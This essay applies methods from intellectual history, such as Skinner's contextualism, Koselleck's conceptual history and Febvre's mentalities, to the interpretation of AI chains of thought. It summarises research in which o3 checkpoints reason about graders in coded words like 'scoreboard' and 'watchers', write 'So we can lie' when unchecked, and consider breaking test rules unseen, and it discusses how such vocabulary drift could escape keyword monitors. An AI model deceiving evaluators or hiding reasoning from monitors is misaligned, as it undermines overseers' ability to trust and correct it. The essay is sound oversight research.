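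Bevir seems to be right that knowing the conventions of a period does not guarantee a correct reading. Daniel Defoe's pamphlet *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters* appeared to recommend hanging religious dissenters, but Defoe was mocking the people who persecuted them. Some of his contemporaries took it literally, although they knew the conventions better than any modern historian can. Historians rely on method because they seldom have an independent way to test an interpretation, but overseers of AI sometimes do.

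Skinner's boldest claim was that there are no perennial problems in philosophy, only individual answers to individual questions. Lamb (2009) points out in *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism* that an author may intend an argument to be abstract enough for readers in any period. In that case, recovering the intention means recovering the abstract argument. Much of what models write is like this. A model working through a geometry problem is dealing with the same question as its reader, so knowing the history of its vocabulary adds little. Context matters more when the model writes about its own situation.

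Skinner's method also assumes that an author is trying to communicate something to somebody. Tan (2023), in *Texts and Traditions in Chinese and Comparative Philosophy*, argues that this limits its use for works such as the *Analects*, which are better understood as a tradition's way of passing on its practices than as one author's message. The method also fits a chain of thought awkwardly, because the model writes it mainly as working notes for its own next steps. An overseer can still ask what a sentence is doing, but often it will be there to serve the reasoning rather than to tell a reader something, as with "let's craft".

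### Following a word and following a concept

Skinner thought in 1969 that trying to write the history of a concept was a mistake, because different people had used the same word with incompatible intentions. Koselleck spent much of his career writing such histories. Reviews in History traces his interest to an early book, *Kritik und Krisis*, which dealt with "critique", "crisis" and "revolution", among other concepts. He later co-edited a multi-volume dictionary of German political and social concepts. According to *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026), his tradition treats concepts as layered, with meanings that accumulate and compete, and firmly distinguishes the words in a text from the concepts behind them.

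Because words and concepts do not always correspond, a historian following Koselleck works in two directions. One is to follow a single word through its senses. "Revolution" named the circling of the planets, and seventeenth-century writers could apply it to politics in a related sense. Hobbes used it for the twenty years when power in England passed from the king to his opponents and back to the king's son. After 1789 people increasingly used the word for an irreversible break with the past.

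The historian then holds the concept fixed and asks which words people used for it. Anyone studying violent political upheaval before 1789 has to look under "rebellion" and "civil war" as well as "revolution", because following only the last word would suggest that earlier writers had nothing to say on the subject. The historian still has to trace the word itself, since a study of the concept alone would miss that "revolution" once carried an expectation of return.

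No one can read every book that uses a common word, so some historians now use word counts. De Bolla, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *The Idea of Liberty 1600-1800*, traced "liberty" and "freedom" through more than 47,000 hand-transcribed texts from the seventeenth century and about 207,000 scanned texts from the eighteenth, which contain more than 33 million pages. They compared how often other words appeared near "liberty" with how often they would have appeared there by chance.

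An example with invented numbers shows the idea. If "liberty" occurs 1,000 times and the researchers look at ten words on either side, they have 20,000 positions to search. If "bondage" makes up one word in 10,000 of the whole collection, chance alone would put it in

$$20{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 2$$

of those positions. If it turns up 40 times, the two words are strongly associated. De Bolla and colleagues did this at distances from five words to a hundred, since grammar can't explain why two words keep appearing a hundred words apart, but a shared topic can. They then looked for sets in which every word was on every other word's list of associates.

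In the 1630s, "liberty" formed such a set with "bondage", "freedome", "slavery", "thraldome", "servitude" and "freed". The set for the 1690s was much the same. By 1770–1800, "liberty" belonged to 82 sets of eight words each, and the strongest of these included "government", "monarchy", "democracy", "tyranny" and "republic". De Bolla and colleagues conclude that people first thought of liberty as belonging to a person, in contrast to slavery, and later as belonging to the state.

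"Liberty" clearly began to appear near different words, but that is weaker evidence that its meaning changed. Between the 1690s and the 1770s, the study also switches from hand-transcribed texts to scanned ones, in which the software gets roughly one word in ten wrong. De Bolla and colleagues reasonably reply that there is no reason to expect such errors to affect one of their words much more than another. A bigger worry is that the subject matter changed. More people wrote about republics after the American and French revolutions, so "liberty" would have acquired new neighbours even if every writer had used it exactly as before. Counting neighbours also can't distinguish a pamphlet that praises liberty from one that mocks it. The researchers themselves treat a sudden jump in the counts as a reason to go back and read the books.

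### How four words shifted in o3

In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* on OpenAI's research blog. In tabletop games, players "metagame" when they use knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the term for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of a task, such as who might be grading the model's behaviour.

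The researchers studied checkpoints from part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training, in five test scenarios. In one, the model answers a private survey about possible upgrades and then has to give a copy to a safety board. In another, it takes a test after learning that a high score will block its deployment. In the third, it is pressured to falsify measurements, and in the fourth, it gets an impossible software task. In the last, it plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate.

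For four words, "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", the researchers recorded how often the model used them to refer to something outside the scenario. In the prisoner's dilemma, "the scoreboard" might be the tally of points in the game, or it might be whatever grades the model's play. The model rarely used the words early in this stretch of training. It used them more as training went on, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the scenario.

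Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe this as a change in what the words meant. That is plausible for "watchers" and "aggregator", which are not the usual English names for a grader, but less clear for "reward". The ordinary word already covers both a prize in a story and the score a developer gives in training, so the model may have kept the meaning and only changed topic. It was certainly writing more about oversight by then. The same doubt applies to "liberty" and the republics, but researchers could settle it for a model by giving an early and a late checkpoint the same half-finished passage about "the aggregator", with the topic already fixed, and comparing how they continue.

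Finding words like "scoreboard" took extensive manual review. Schoen and Nitishinskaya contrast them with "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", which sometimes appear in degenerate reasoning. Readers notice these three words because the sentences around them are incoherent. A sentence about a scoreboard can look like ordinary English, so readers will notice something odd only if they ask which scoreboard it refers to.

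METR had noticed that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was being tested but named the wrong tester, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Surprisingly, the model in OpenAI's study also wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" in the five scenarios, and used it for a range of things loosely connected with deception, evaluation or alignment. Some uses came up when the model was recalling "similar tasks" that may never have existed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya break these figures down by scenario but not by checkpoint, so we can't tell from them whether the word came to cover more during training.

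The transcripts also contain the reverse case, where several words refer to one concept. In the survey scenario, the model writes about maximising the "final reward" and then about caring only for the "grade". The researchers say it uses "reward", "grade" and "score" somewhat interchangeably. In the measurements scenario, it refers to apparently the same thing as "the evaluation" in one sentence and "the training environment" in the next.

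An overseer who searched for "grader" and "evaluation" would therefore miss a chain that mentions only "watchers". Adding the new words to the list would help for a while, but "aggregator" also appears in harmless sentences about software. A list made for one checkpoint also might not suit the next. The study did not test a word filter, so nobody knows how much one would miss.

Historians have measured a similar loss. In *Matching Meaning at Scale*, Wu, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) searched 32 million pages of eighteenth-century books for responses to John Locke. They compared a program that matches wording with one that searches by meaning, which turns each passage into a list of numbers and looks for similar lists. For two passages from Locke, matching the wording found 22 works, and searching by meaning found 313 more after specialists removed the false hits. Wu and colleagues chose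 these passages partly because early samples looked promising, so the gap would probably be smaller for most others.

Even the search by meaning favoured passages that shared vocabulary with Locke. This is a problem for an overseer who wants to use such a program to find a concept under new names. The program learned from ordinary usage, in which "watchers" is more likely to refer to birdwatchers than to an AI's overseers.

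### Skinner's four errors in a transcript

Skinner used the term "mythologies" for four mistakes that historians make when they bring their own expectations to a text. Overseers can easily make the same mistakes when they read a chain of thought, though nobody has measured how often they do.

The *mythology of doctrines* is the expectation that a writer must have a position on every topic the historian thinks belongs to the subject. Skinner's 1969 essay gives the example of Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century political thinker who made some remarks about a ruler's executive role and the people's legislative role, which he derived from Aristotle. Modern scholars argued over whether he held the doctrine of the separation of powers and whether he founded it. That doctrine belongs to a debate about political freedom whose terms did not exist until long after his death.

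An overseer with a checklist of worries can do the same to a model. In the survey scenario, the model decided that the board couldn't check its answers and wrote "So we can lie". This is worrying, and it is good evidence of how the model was weighing that choice, but it would take evidence from other scenarios to show a general policy of lying whenever nobody is checking. Some of the overseer's questions may not fit the model at all. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found it hard to say whether the model thought it was in training or in an evaluation, possibly because it didn't distinguish between the two.

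In another form of the same mythology, the historian criticises a writer for leaving a doctrine out. Skinner replied, "Failing presupposes trying". A report that a model "failed to consider" its users' interests implies that it was trying to consider them, when the subject may never have come up.

Historians fall into the *mythology of coherence* when they turn scattered or conflicting statements into a system. Locke defended strongly authoritarian views in his early works, and only in his fifties defended the views for which people call him a liberal. Skinner complained that historians who label Locke's politics as a whole liberal have to treat Locke at thirty as not yet Locke. An overseer makes the same mistake by pooling chains of thought from several checkpoints and describing what "o3" believes.

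Contradictions can also appear within one chain of thought. In the test scenario, the model had instructions not to use code. It wrote that nobody could know if it did, and shortly afterwards wrote that they would know, because they could see the code run. The model seems to have changed its mind. A determined reader could combine the two statements into a cunning plan, but Skinner preferred the simplest explanation, that an apparent contradiction may just be a contradiction.

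The *mythology of prolepsis* confuses a text's later significance with what its author was doing. Historians have written that Locke's theory of signs anticipated the metaphysics of George Berkeley, but Locke can hardly have intended to anticipate a philosopher who published after him. Likewise, someone who knows that late checkpoints use "scoreboard" for whatever is grading them may read an early, innocent use the same way and conclude that the model was already gaming its tests. The early use may have helped produce the later habit, if training happened to reward it, but that effect doesn't show what the model was doing at the time.

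Overseers who have another language model do the reading face the same problem. In an interview with Bruno Cousin, the literary scholar Mark Algee-Hewitt notes that a model answering questions about how people in the nineteenth century understood the moon will eventually include something from the Apollo landings. Similarly, a model exposed to later AI systems' output could read their usage into an earlier system's words.

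The *mythology of parochialism* is the mistake of inferring a connection because something looks familiar. Historians had claimed that Hobbes influenced Locke, although Locke never explicitly discusses him. Skinner wanted evidence that the two doctrines were really similar, that the later writer couldn't have found the idea anywhere else, and that coincidence was unlikely, and the claim about Hobbes did not meet this standard.

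An overseer could make this error with the word "Redwood" by concluding that Redwood Research wrote the test, or that the model is drawing on that organisation's papers. The word is poor evidence of either if the model uses it for almost anything to do with AI safety. Skinner's second condition is especially hard to meet here, because many other people have written about the same subjects.

Skinner's rule that a description of what an author meant must be one the author could accept gives less protection against misreading models than against misreading historical figures. It rules out many readings of Marsilius, who had never heard of the separation of powers. A model's training data covers deception, reward and scheming, so an overseer who uses those concepts to interpret its reasoning is seldom guilty of anachronism in Skinner's sense. The interpretation can still be wrong in ways the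 rule won't catch.

### The context an overseer may lack

A historian of *The Prince* can read the other advice-books in a library. The nearest equivalent for a model is its training data, which would help show where the loose use of "Redwood" came from and whether "aggregator" was already a common name for a grading program in some technical writing. Outsiders can seldom see that data. Even a developer may find that a phrase has thousands of possible sources, with nothing to indicate which mattered.

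Earlier checkpoints are just as important. Someone with only the finished model might well notice that it uses "scoreboard" in an unusual way, but couldn't tell whether this was a recent shift or a habit from the beginning. They therefore couldn't use Koselleck's first direction, which follows a word through its senses. Anyone with enough transcripts can still use the second, by collecting passages about grading and listing the words the model uses in them.

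Answering Skinner's question about what a writer was doing also requires knowing the occasion for the writing. For a chain of thought, this includes the full instructions, the tools available and, during training, how the developer scored the answer. A remark about hidden tests looks suspicious when nothing in the chain has suggested there are any, but routine if the model was trained for months on programming tasks scored by hidden tests.

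Developers could supply much of the missing context without releasing the training data or the model. For each odd word, they could publish its frequency at several checkpoints and a random sample of the passages where it occurs. Fifty passages containing "scoreboard" from an early checkpoint and fifty from a late one, each with its task instructions, would probably be enough for an outside reader to see whether the model had begun to use the word to mean something else.

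## Describing the habits of thought of a whole group

Overseers who have worked out what one model means by "scoreboard" will want to know whether the next model means the same. Developers train too many models and save too many checkpoints for anyone to study each one from scratch. Historians of mentalities have a similar problem when they generalize from a few surviving texts to the habits of a whole population. Some have tried to infer those habits from the vocabulary of a period, others from counts of what people wrote in routine documents.

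### Febvre's argument about atheism

In 1922 the literary scholar Abel Lefranc presented François Rabelais, who wrote comic novels about giants, as a militant atheist. Lucien Febvre, co-founder of the journal *Annales*, replied in 1942 with *The Problem of Unbelief in the Sixteenth Century*. In a passage quoted in Laudator Temporis Acti's *The Unforgivable Sin* (2022), he objects to historians who isolate a writer from his contemporaries, find a passage that suits modern feelings, and classify him in modern terms. Febvre wanted to establish first what Rabelais's contemporaries were able to think.

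He believed that this depended on their mental tools (*outillage mental*), meaning the words, grammar, concepts, methods of calculation and sciences that a period offers to anyone who thinks in it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Christianity organised French life from baptism to burial. People could mock priests and still be Christians, but leaving the religion altogether would have taken an extraordinary effort of thought.
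2. Such an effort needs reasons behind it. Without them, an irreverent remark is only a passing opinion.
3. Reasons need words. French had no established terms for "absolute" and "relative", "abstract" and "concrete", or "causality" and "regularity", and the Latin of the schools did not make up for them.
4. Reasons also need a body of knowledge to draw on. No philosophy independent of Christianity was available, and no science could yet show that nature runs by laws that rule out miracles.
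5. The many accusations of atheism from the period prove nothing, because "atheist" was an all-purpose insult.

Febvre concluded that Rabelais could not have been the atheist Lefranc described.

Historians disagree about how much Febvre's argument rules out. Buchanan, in *English Literature and the Invention of Atheism, 1564–1611* (2020), points out that Febvre allowed "atheist" to mean at least an unbeliever, and denied only that anyone then could reject precise theological claims on reasoned grounds, as modern atheists do. Susan Reynolds, in *Social Mentalities and the case of Medieval Scepticism* (1991), reads him as holding that sixteenth-century intellectuals lacked the equipment for twentieth-century unbelief, which is hard to deny but not very surprising. Many historians took away the bolder claim that unbelief had been impossible, and so stopped looking for it. According to the historian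 David Wootton, whom Buchanan quotes, the history of unbelief then "became, and long remained, intellectually disreputable".

### From a missing word to a missing concept

The word "atheist" came into common use in the sixteenth century, as Ryrie notes in *How the Reformation Trained Us to be Sceptics* (2018). Febvre thought the word had arrived without the modern concept, and Hoffmann's *Atheism as a Devotional Category* (2010) offers some evidence for this. Hoffmann collects descriptions of atheists as a "sect", a "school" and a "confraternity", and suggests that people found it hard to picture unbelief except as another of the competing churches around them. But Hoffmann thinks the word was more than an empty slur, because it gave believers an opposite to define themselves against and so let them see their own faith as a choice.

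Some writers also used the word quite exactly. In 1578 the Catholic translator Gregory Martin defined an atheist as someone who acknowledges no God, and argued that Catholics who attended Protestant services would look like people of no religion. That may have been unfair to them, but Martin was applying a definition. Buchanan describes how the Protestant William Whitaker, accused of atheism in a later quarrel over Bible translation, demanded that his opponent use the term more strictly, which would make no sense if the word had no meaning.

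An English dialogue of 1564 by William Bullein contains the opposite case, a concept without the usual word. A doctor sends the servants out of the room and tells his patient that he is neither Catholic, Protestant nor Anabaptist but a "Nulla fidian", from the Latin for "no faith". English writers seldom used "atheist" at the time. The dialogue shows that an author could expect readers to follow the idea, but it doesn't prove that such doctors existed, since this one is fictional and Bullein was a committed Protestant. The doctor adds that there are many of "our sect", so even he fits Hoffmann's description.

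People could also borrow arguments from the ancient world. A 1983 review in The New York Review of Books lists several available sources, including Lucretius, whose poem explains the world by atoms, and Celsus, a pagan whose attacks on Christianity survived because the theologian Origen quoted them to refute them. In the same year as his book on Rabelais, Febvre published a study of the *Cymbalum Mundi*, an anonymous work of 1537, in which he argued that its author had used Celsus to attack Christianity. The reviewer concludes that Febvre had refuted his own thesis, and adds that historians never know enough about a period to say safely that nobody in it had a particular thought.

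Wootton supplied another counterexample in his 1983 book on Paolo Sarpi, a Venetian friar whose private papers contain philosophical and historical arguments against Christianity. Wootton interprets Sarpi's public career through these papers and finds a considered hostility to doctrinal religion. Sarpi was born only a year or so before Rabelais died, so a defender of Febvre could say that the mental tools had improved by Sarpi's time. But Sarpi had good reason to keep such thoughts to himself, so his case is still a problem for anyone who judges what people in a period could think by what they published.

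The philosophical question is whether someone can have a concept that their language cannot express. In *Can We Ascribe to Past Thinkers Concepts They Had No Linguistic Means to Express?* (1997), Prudovsky defends the historian Alexandre Koyré for crediting Galileo with the concept of inertial mass. Inertial mass is a body's resistance to a change in its motion, as distinct from its weight, and neither Galileo nor his contemporaries could express it. Prudovsky argues that historians need not reconstruct a thinker's concepts solely from the linguistic conventions of the time.

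This seems right, provided the person's reasoning shows evidence of the concept. A shopkeeper who has no word for "profit margin" may still raise every price by the same share when costs go up. He has something close to the concept if he does this with goods he has never sold before, but he may not if he merely copies the shop next door. A historian who is free to ascribe unspoken concepts can also easily abuse that freedom by finding modern ones everywhere, as Lefranc did.

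Febvre's point about vocabulary is therefore the weakest part of his argument. Bullein could name an unbeliever in two words, but he could not have invented a physics that explained the heavens without God. The lack of supporting knowledge is better evidence than the lack of words for what people could have argued, though it is weak evidence of what they could have doubted.

An overseer makes the same weak inference by concluding that a model has no concept of a grader because it never writes "grader". The model may use other words for the concept, as "watchers" and "aggregator" in o3's chains of thought show. Models also start with nearly the whole English vocabulary, so the absence of a word is better evidence of a model's habits than of its abilities.

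### Counting clauses in wills

Michel Vovelle tried to track belief by counting. For part of his study *Piété baroque et déchristianisation en Provence au XVIIIe siècle* (1973), he used nearly 2,000 wills that Provençal notables registered with the local royal courts in the eighteenth century. Wills suit this method because they are dated, plentiful and similar in form, and because people made them with death in mind.

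Vovelle went through the wills clause by clause, noting whether the testator called on the Virgin and the saints, asked for a particular burial place or funeral procession, paid for masses for his soul, or left money to a religious brotherhood. He could then compare the proportions over time, between men and women, and between towns. Roughly 80% of the notables asked for masses up to about 1750, but only about half did by the 1780s. Long religious openings also gave way to short ones, and women kept to the old practices longer than men.

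The wills certainly changed, but beliefs may not have. Notaries wrote the wills, and a new generation of them may simply have preferred a plainer style. Philippe Ariès, who wrote a history of attitudes to death, suggested that people stopped putting the masses in a legal document because they had begun to trust their families to arrange them, which would mean the figures reflect a change in family life.

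This objection is weaker for some clauses than for others. A notary could add or drop a pious opening without the client caring much, but masses cost the heirs money. A fall in paid masses is therefore better evidence than a fall in invocations of the saints, although Ariès's explanation could still account for the fall in masses.

The same caution applies to counting phrases in chains of thought. If the share of chains that mention a grader falls by half between two checkpoints, the model may be reasoning about graders less, using other words for them, or no longer writing that part of its reasoning down. The closest equivalent to a paid mass is an action, such as opening the file that contains the hidden tests. If the model opens that file as often as before but mentions graders half as often, only what it writes has changed.

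### Uniform groups and empty explanations

Percentages at least allow for people who differ from the majority. Febvre wrote about "the men of the sixteenth century" as if they shared one outlook, and Carlo Ginzburg complained that Febvre had based this generalisation on a small group of educated people. He also criticised the history of mentalities in general for its "decidedly classless character".

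Ginzburg's miller, Menocchio, is a good counterexample. He told his inquisitors that in the beginning everything was chaos, and that a mass formed out of it as cheese forms from milk. Worms appeared in the cheese, and these were the angels. God was among them and had come from the same mass. Menocchio had read perhaps a dozen books and had far fewer of Febvre's tools than Rabelais did, but he used the familiar example of cheese to work out an account of creation. It was a long way from anything a priest had taught him, though it wasn't atheism.

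Menocchio's case is enough to refute the claim that nobody in the period could think outside Christian doctrine, but it doesn't show how many people did. Ginzburg believed that the miller drew on an old oral culture that peasants shared. That reading treats him as evidence of how peasants thought as a group, and the other evidence for that is thin. Paola Zambelli titled a 1979 article "One, two, three, a thousand Menocchios?" There were at least some other doubters. *Social Mentalities and the case of Medieval Scepticism* cites studies of thirteenth-century popular belief and of the Spanish town of Soria in the late fifteenth century that both found sweeping unbelief well before Rabelais.

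G. E. R. Lloyd, a Cambridge historian of ancient science, made a different objection in *Demystifying Mentalities* (1990). He argued that historians who attribute a belief to a mentality have usually just described the belief again. One of his targets was the philosopher Lucien Lévy-Bruhl, from whom Febvre had taken the idea of a "primitive" mentality. Saying that people accept contradictions because they have a pre-logical mentality explains nothing if the only evidence for that mentality is that they accept contradictions. The notion is also hard to apply to individuals. A farmer may perform a ritual for rain and then use ordinary reasoning to dig an irrigation ditch, and it is odd to say that he changes mentality between the two.

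Lloyd proposed studying the situations in which people communicate: who was speaking to whom, what counted as winning an argument, and which explicit concepts the speakers could use. One of his cases is the distinction between literal and metaphorical speech, which Aristotle used against rivals. Aristotle complained, for instance, that when Empedocles called the sea the sweat of the earth, this might do for poetry but did not explain why the sea is salty. Earlier Greeks had not specified which they meant because nobody had yet demanded it, not because they had a mentality that confused the two. Similarly, Lloyd linked the Greek taste for strict proof to public argument in law courts and assemblies, whereas Chinese thinkers more often had a ruler to persuade.

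This approach is easier to test than Febvre's, because situations vary while the people stay the same. It also suits models, because developers can vary a model's situation one condition at a time. An overseer who explains cheating by a model's "reward-hacking mindset" repeats Lévy-Bruhl's circular reasoning. It is more useful to find out whether the model cheats when a program scores its work but not when a person does, or whether an odd word appears in its chain of thought but never in its replies to users.

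### Whether models form a group

Villagers share habits because they talk to each other and grow up among the same neighbours. Models might instead share habits because developers train them on much of the same human text, sometimes start several from the same checkpoint, and sometimes train one on another's output. Clark and colleagues found similar awkward constructions in recent models from four developers, and Schoen saw "let's craft" persist through several generations. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning that METR had published. It contains the words "Ear illusions", and o3 also uses "illusions" often.

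None of this shows which part of training produces the shared habit. Sullivan and Koller compared two kinds of training directly, and their work is the best evidence so far on the causes of language drift. They first define drift as a distance between the model and human language. Let $P$ be the probabilities with which people would write each chain of thought $z$ and answer $y$ in response to a prompt $x$, and let $\pi$ be the model's probabilities. Then

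$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{z,y}P(z,y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y\mid x)}{\pi(z,y\mid x)}\right]$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages it over prompts. Suppose people choose one phrase 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. A model that uses each half the time has a drift of about 0.37. If it uses the popular phrase only 1% of the time, its drift is about 3.8, and the drift grows without limit as the model's use of that phrase approaches zero. The measure responds to the loss of phrases that people use, which is not quite the same as how strange the model's text has become.

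Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems about this quantity. The first is that reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers permits unlimited drift. To prove this, they imagine a model that always writes the chain a person would be least likely to write, followed by the right answer. Developers could mix more and more of this model into the original without lowering the reward.

The second theorem concerns supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. Drift is bounded in this case because the examples include the reasoning chains, and training penalizes the model for departing from them. The bound could be high, and Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular supervised run might drift further than a particular reinforcement learning run.

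Under the third theorem, loosening any limit on drift allows a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller take this to mean that developers cannot keep chains readable without giving up some performance. But the theorem's measure of drift covers answers as well as chains. A model that writes textbook English and always answers correctly would be readable to anyone, yet its drift would be infinite by definition because people sometimes get the problem wrong and the model never does.

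Sullivan and Koller respond to this difficulty by considering problems that people usually get wrong. If a model wrote the usual human reasoning but reached right answers, that reasoning would have to mean something different from what it means when people write it. That is true, but the model could instead write the clear, correct reasoning that a few people manage. The theorem allows this, so it does not prove that better models must be harder to read.

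### Thirty training runs

The first theorem shows that drift can happen, and Sullivan and Koller wanted to know when it does. Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to the original model. Sullivan and Koller therefore expected little drift on tasks the model could already do, where training only has to bring out existing behaviour. On new tasks the model has to find new behaviour, and they expected odd language to accompany it.

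They used three small models that had been trained only to continue text: Llama and Gemma, with about one billion parameters (adjustable numbers) each, and Qwen, with 1.5 billion. They trained each model on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, separately with reinforcement learning and with imitation. They repeated each combination with five random seeds, for 30 runs in total.

To measure legibility, they cut each chain of thought off at ten points, from the start to nine-tenths of the way through. Three other small models, trained to follow instructions, received the partial chain without the original problem and predicted the answer it was leading to. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the first model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. In a second version, the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training made the predictions.

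The last two columns below summarise the difference between reinforcement and imitation across all the cuts, for each run's best checkpoint. They are areas under a curve, not percentages. A negative score means readers found the reinforcement-trained chains harder to follow.

| Model | Accuracy after reinforcement | Accuracy after imitation | Score with outside readers | Score with sibling runs as readers |
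|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Qwen is the exception that Sullivan and Koller had predicted. Before training, it already reached the right answer on about 61% of problems, but on two-thirds of those it then generated further questions, which spoiled its final answer. Most of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma initially reached the right answer on only 8% and 3% of problems, so they had much more to learn. Since imitation left those two more accurate than reinforcement did, Sullivan and Koller also compared checkpoints of about equal accuracy. The scores with outside readers hardly changed, at −0.28 for Llama, −0.18 for Gemma and 0.01 for Qwen.

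The chains are slightly odd. In one problem, Siobhan has two fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25, and a reinforcement-trained Llama wrote "2 - 25 = 23". In another, Lily has 50 friends and Amy has 20 more. Gemma wrote that Lily's total was 100, added 20, and correctly gave 120 for both girls together, although "Lily's total" no longer referred to Lily's friends. The answers also depended on the chains. When Sullivan and Koller replaced a Llama chain with one of similar length from a different problem, the probability of the original answer fell by roughly 0.6 to 0.7.

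For Llama and Gemma, sibling runs were also worse at interpreting each other's chains of thought after reinforcement learning than after imitation training. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction, although all five started from the same model and were trained on the same problems. If so, their common origin does not make them a group with a common language.

The scores don't fully support that conclusion. A chain that is hard for everybody will also be hard for siblings, so a low score doesn't by itself show a private dialect. For both models the gap was smaller with siblings than with outsiders, which could mean that the siblings shared some habits, but the two sets of readers differ in ability, so this comparison is only suggestive. A more telling test would have each run read both its own chains and its siblings', because a run with a private dialect should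 do much better on its own chains.

The experiment has other limits. It used one set of school problems and very small models, whose chains stayed far more readable than the worst from large commercial models. No person read the chains to score their legibility. A reader model can also guess the answer late because the chain puts off the decisive step, even if every word is plain. Sullivan and Koller did not test the third theorem experimentally. The link between new tasks and drift rests on three models. One of them, Qwen, behaved differently, and it differs from the other two in more than its arithmetic.

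### What one run can tell an overseer about another

A glossary made from one training run can only suggest what words might mean in the next. If "aggregator" meant the grader in one run, the overseer has reason to look at that word first in a sibling run, but should check a sample of passages before relying on the old meaning. The conditions of training probably carry over better than the vocabulary. An overseer who knows that a model had to learn an unfamiliar task and was rewarded only for its answers has some reason to expect word meanings to drift, without knowing which words will be affected.

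To describe a group of runs, an overseer has to sample runs as well as chains. Ten thousand chains from one run describe only that run, just as ten thousand conversations with Menocchio would describe only Menocchio. Suppose an overseer studies $n$ independent runs thoroughly and finds a habit in none of them. If a proportion $p$ of all such runs have the habit, the chance of missing it every time is $(1-p)^n$. With five runs, this chance stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 45%. So finding no sign of a habit in five runs, the number Sullivan and Koller had for each model and method, is compatible with the habit appearing in 40% of all such runs.

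A single positive case is more informative. If a model learns in one training run to write about its grader in a way that looks like ordinary English, developers can no longer say that their kind of training never produces this, though they still don't know how common it is.

The problem matters most to developers who use one model to monitor another. Sullivan and Koller warn that even a model trained on the same data may not reliably follow the other's chains of reasoning. Developers can check this before deployment with the same guessing test, in which the monitor sees partial chains from the model it will watch and tries to predict the answer. They would have to repeat the test after each new round of training and use the kind of work the model will do, since a monitor that can follow school arithmetic may still fail to follow a long programming task.

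## Deciding how much good sense to assume

A reader who finds a statement foolish can blame the writer or his own reading. Kuhn spent weeks unsure which to blame for what looked foolish in Aristotle's *Physics*. In *Transcription of Thomas S. Kuhn’s “Does Knowledge ‘Grow’?”* (2024), the notes for a 1976 lecture, he recalls that two things stopped him from dismissing Aristotle as a dreadful physicist. Aristotle had done good work on animals, and many people had taken the *Physics* seriously for a very long time, which was hard to understand if it meant what Kuhn thought it meant. Kuhn therefore based his charitable reading on evidence about Aristotle, not just on courtesy.

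### How "motion" changed its meaning

For Newton, motion is a state that a body stays in until something interferes. Kuhn came to see that Aristotle's *kinesis* is a change from one state to another. Such changes usually go one way. A sick man may recover unaided, for example, but something has to make him ill. Falling should therefore have a natural end too, which for a stone is the centre of the universe.

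Aristotle's denial of empty space then makes sense too. He treated matter as a neutral base, present wherever a body could be, and a body as a portion of that base with enough qualities to make it a particular thing. Empty space would be somewhere a body could be but matter was not, which is a contradiction. Aristotle could have defined matter differently, but he would have had to give up much of his physics. If a void were possible, the universe could extend beyond matter, perhaps infinitely. An infinite universe has no centre, and Aristotle explained the fall of stones as natural motion toward the centre.

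Kuhn called claims that support each other in this way the core of a theory. The core permits but doesn't dictate the claims in the theory's periphery, where Kuhn was willing to find mistakes. For example, Aristotle's rule relating a body's speed to the force on it and the resistance to it leads to a contradiction, and few of his successors liked either of his suggestions about what keeps a thrown stone moving. An interpreter has more reason to be patient with a strange claim that supports many others than with one that supports none.

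*What Did Aristotle Teach Kuhn?* quotes Kuhn's 1977 advice to his students to look first for the "apparent absurdities" in an important thinker's work and ask how a "sensible person" could have written them. Once those passages make sense, he added, the reader will find that more central ones have changed their meaning. The advice is about important thinkers, who have usually shown good sense elsewhere.

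Coherence alone can mislead, since an ingenious reader can make almost any text seem coherent. Sometimes a new reading implied that the writer should also have held some other belief and recorded it in a particular place, and Kuhn would look there and find it. He found this kind of support the most persuasive, but his most famous reading, of Aristotle, lacked it. He crossed out a remark saying so, then restored it when he revised the lecture in 1980.

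### Witchcraft and the falling granary

The British anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard, who lived among the Azande of central Africa in the late 1920s, extended charity to beliefs he was sure were false. He begins *The Notion of Witchcraft explains Unfortunate Events*, a chapter of his 1937 book on the Azande, by stating that witches as the Azande conceive them "clearly cannot exist". He then shows how sensibly people reasoned about witches.

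The Azande often sat under a raised granary to escape the heat, and sometimes one collapsed and hurt them. They knew that termites had eaten the supports, and they knew why people had been sitting there. They wanted to explain why it fell at the moment when these particular people were underneath, and they blamed witchcraft. People in Evans-Pritchard's own culture called it a coincidence and had no further explanation. The Azande described witchcraft as the "second spear", after the hunter who puts a second spear into an animal and shares the credit for killing it.

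Evans-Pritchard argued with the Azande about witchcraft. When a boy blamed it for a cut he had got from a tree stump, Evans-Pritchard told him he had been careless. The boy agreed that witchcraft had not put the stump there. But he said he had been watching for stumps, as everyone did, and asked why this cut had festered when most heal quickly. The Azande did not accept witchcraft as an excuse for misconduct, either. When a man who had lied to Evans-Pritchard said he had been bewitched, everyone present laughed.

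None of the Azande stated any of this as a theory, and Evans-Pritchard thought it useless to ask for one. He worked out the principles by comparing dozens of misfortunes that people blamed on witchcraft with dozens that they blamed on something else.

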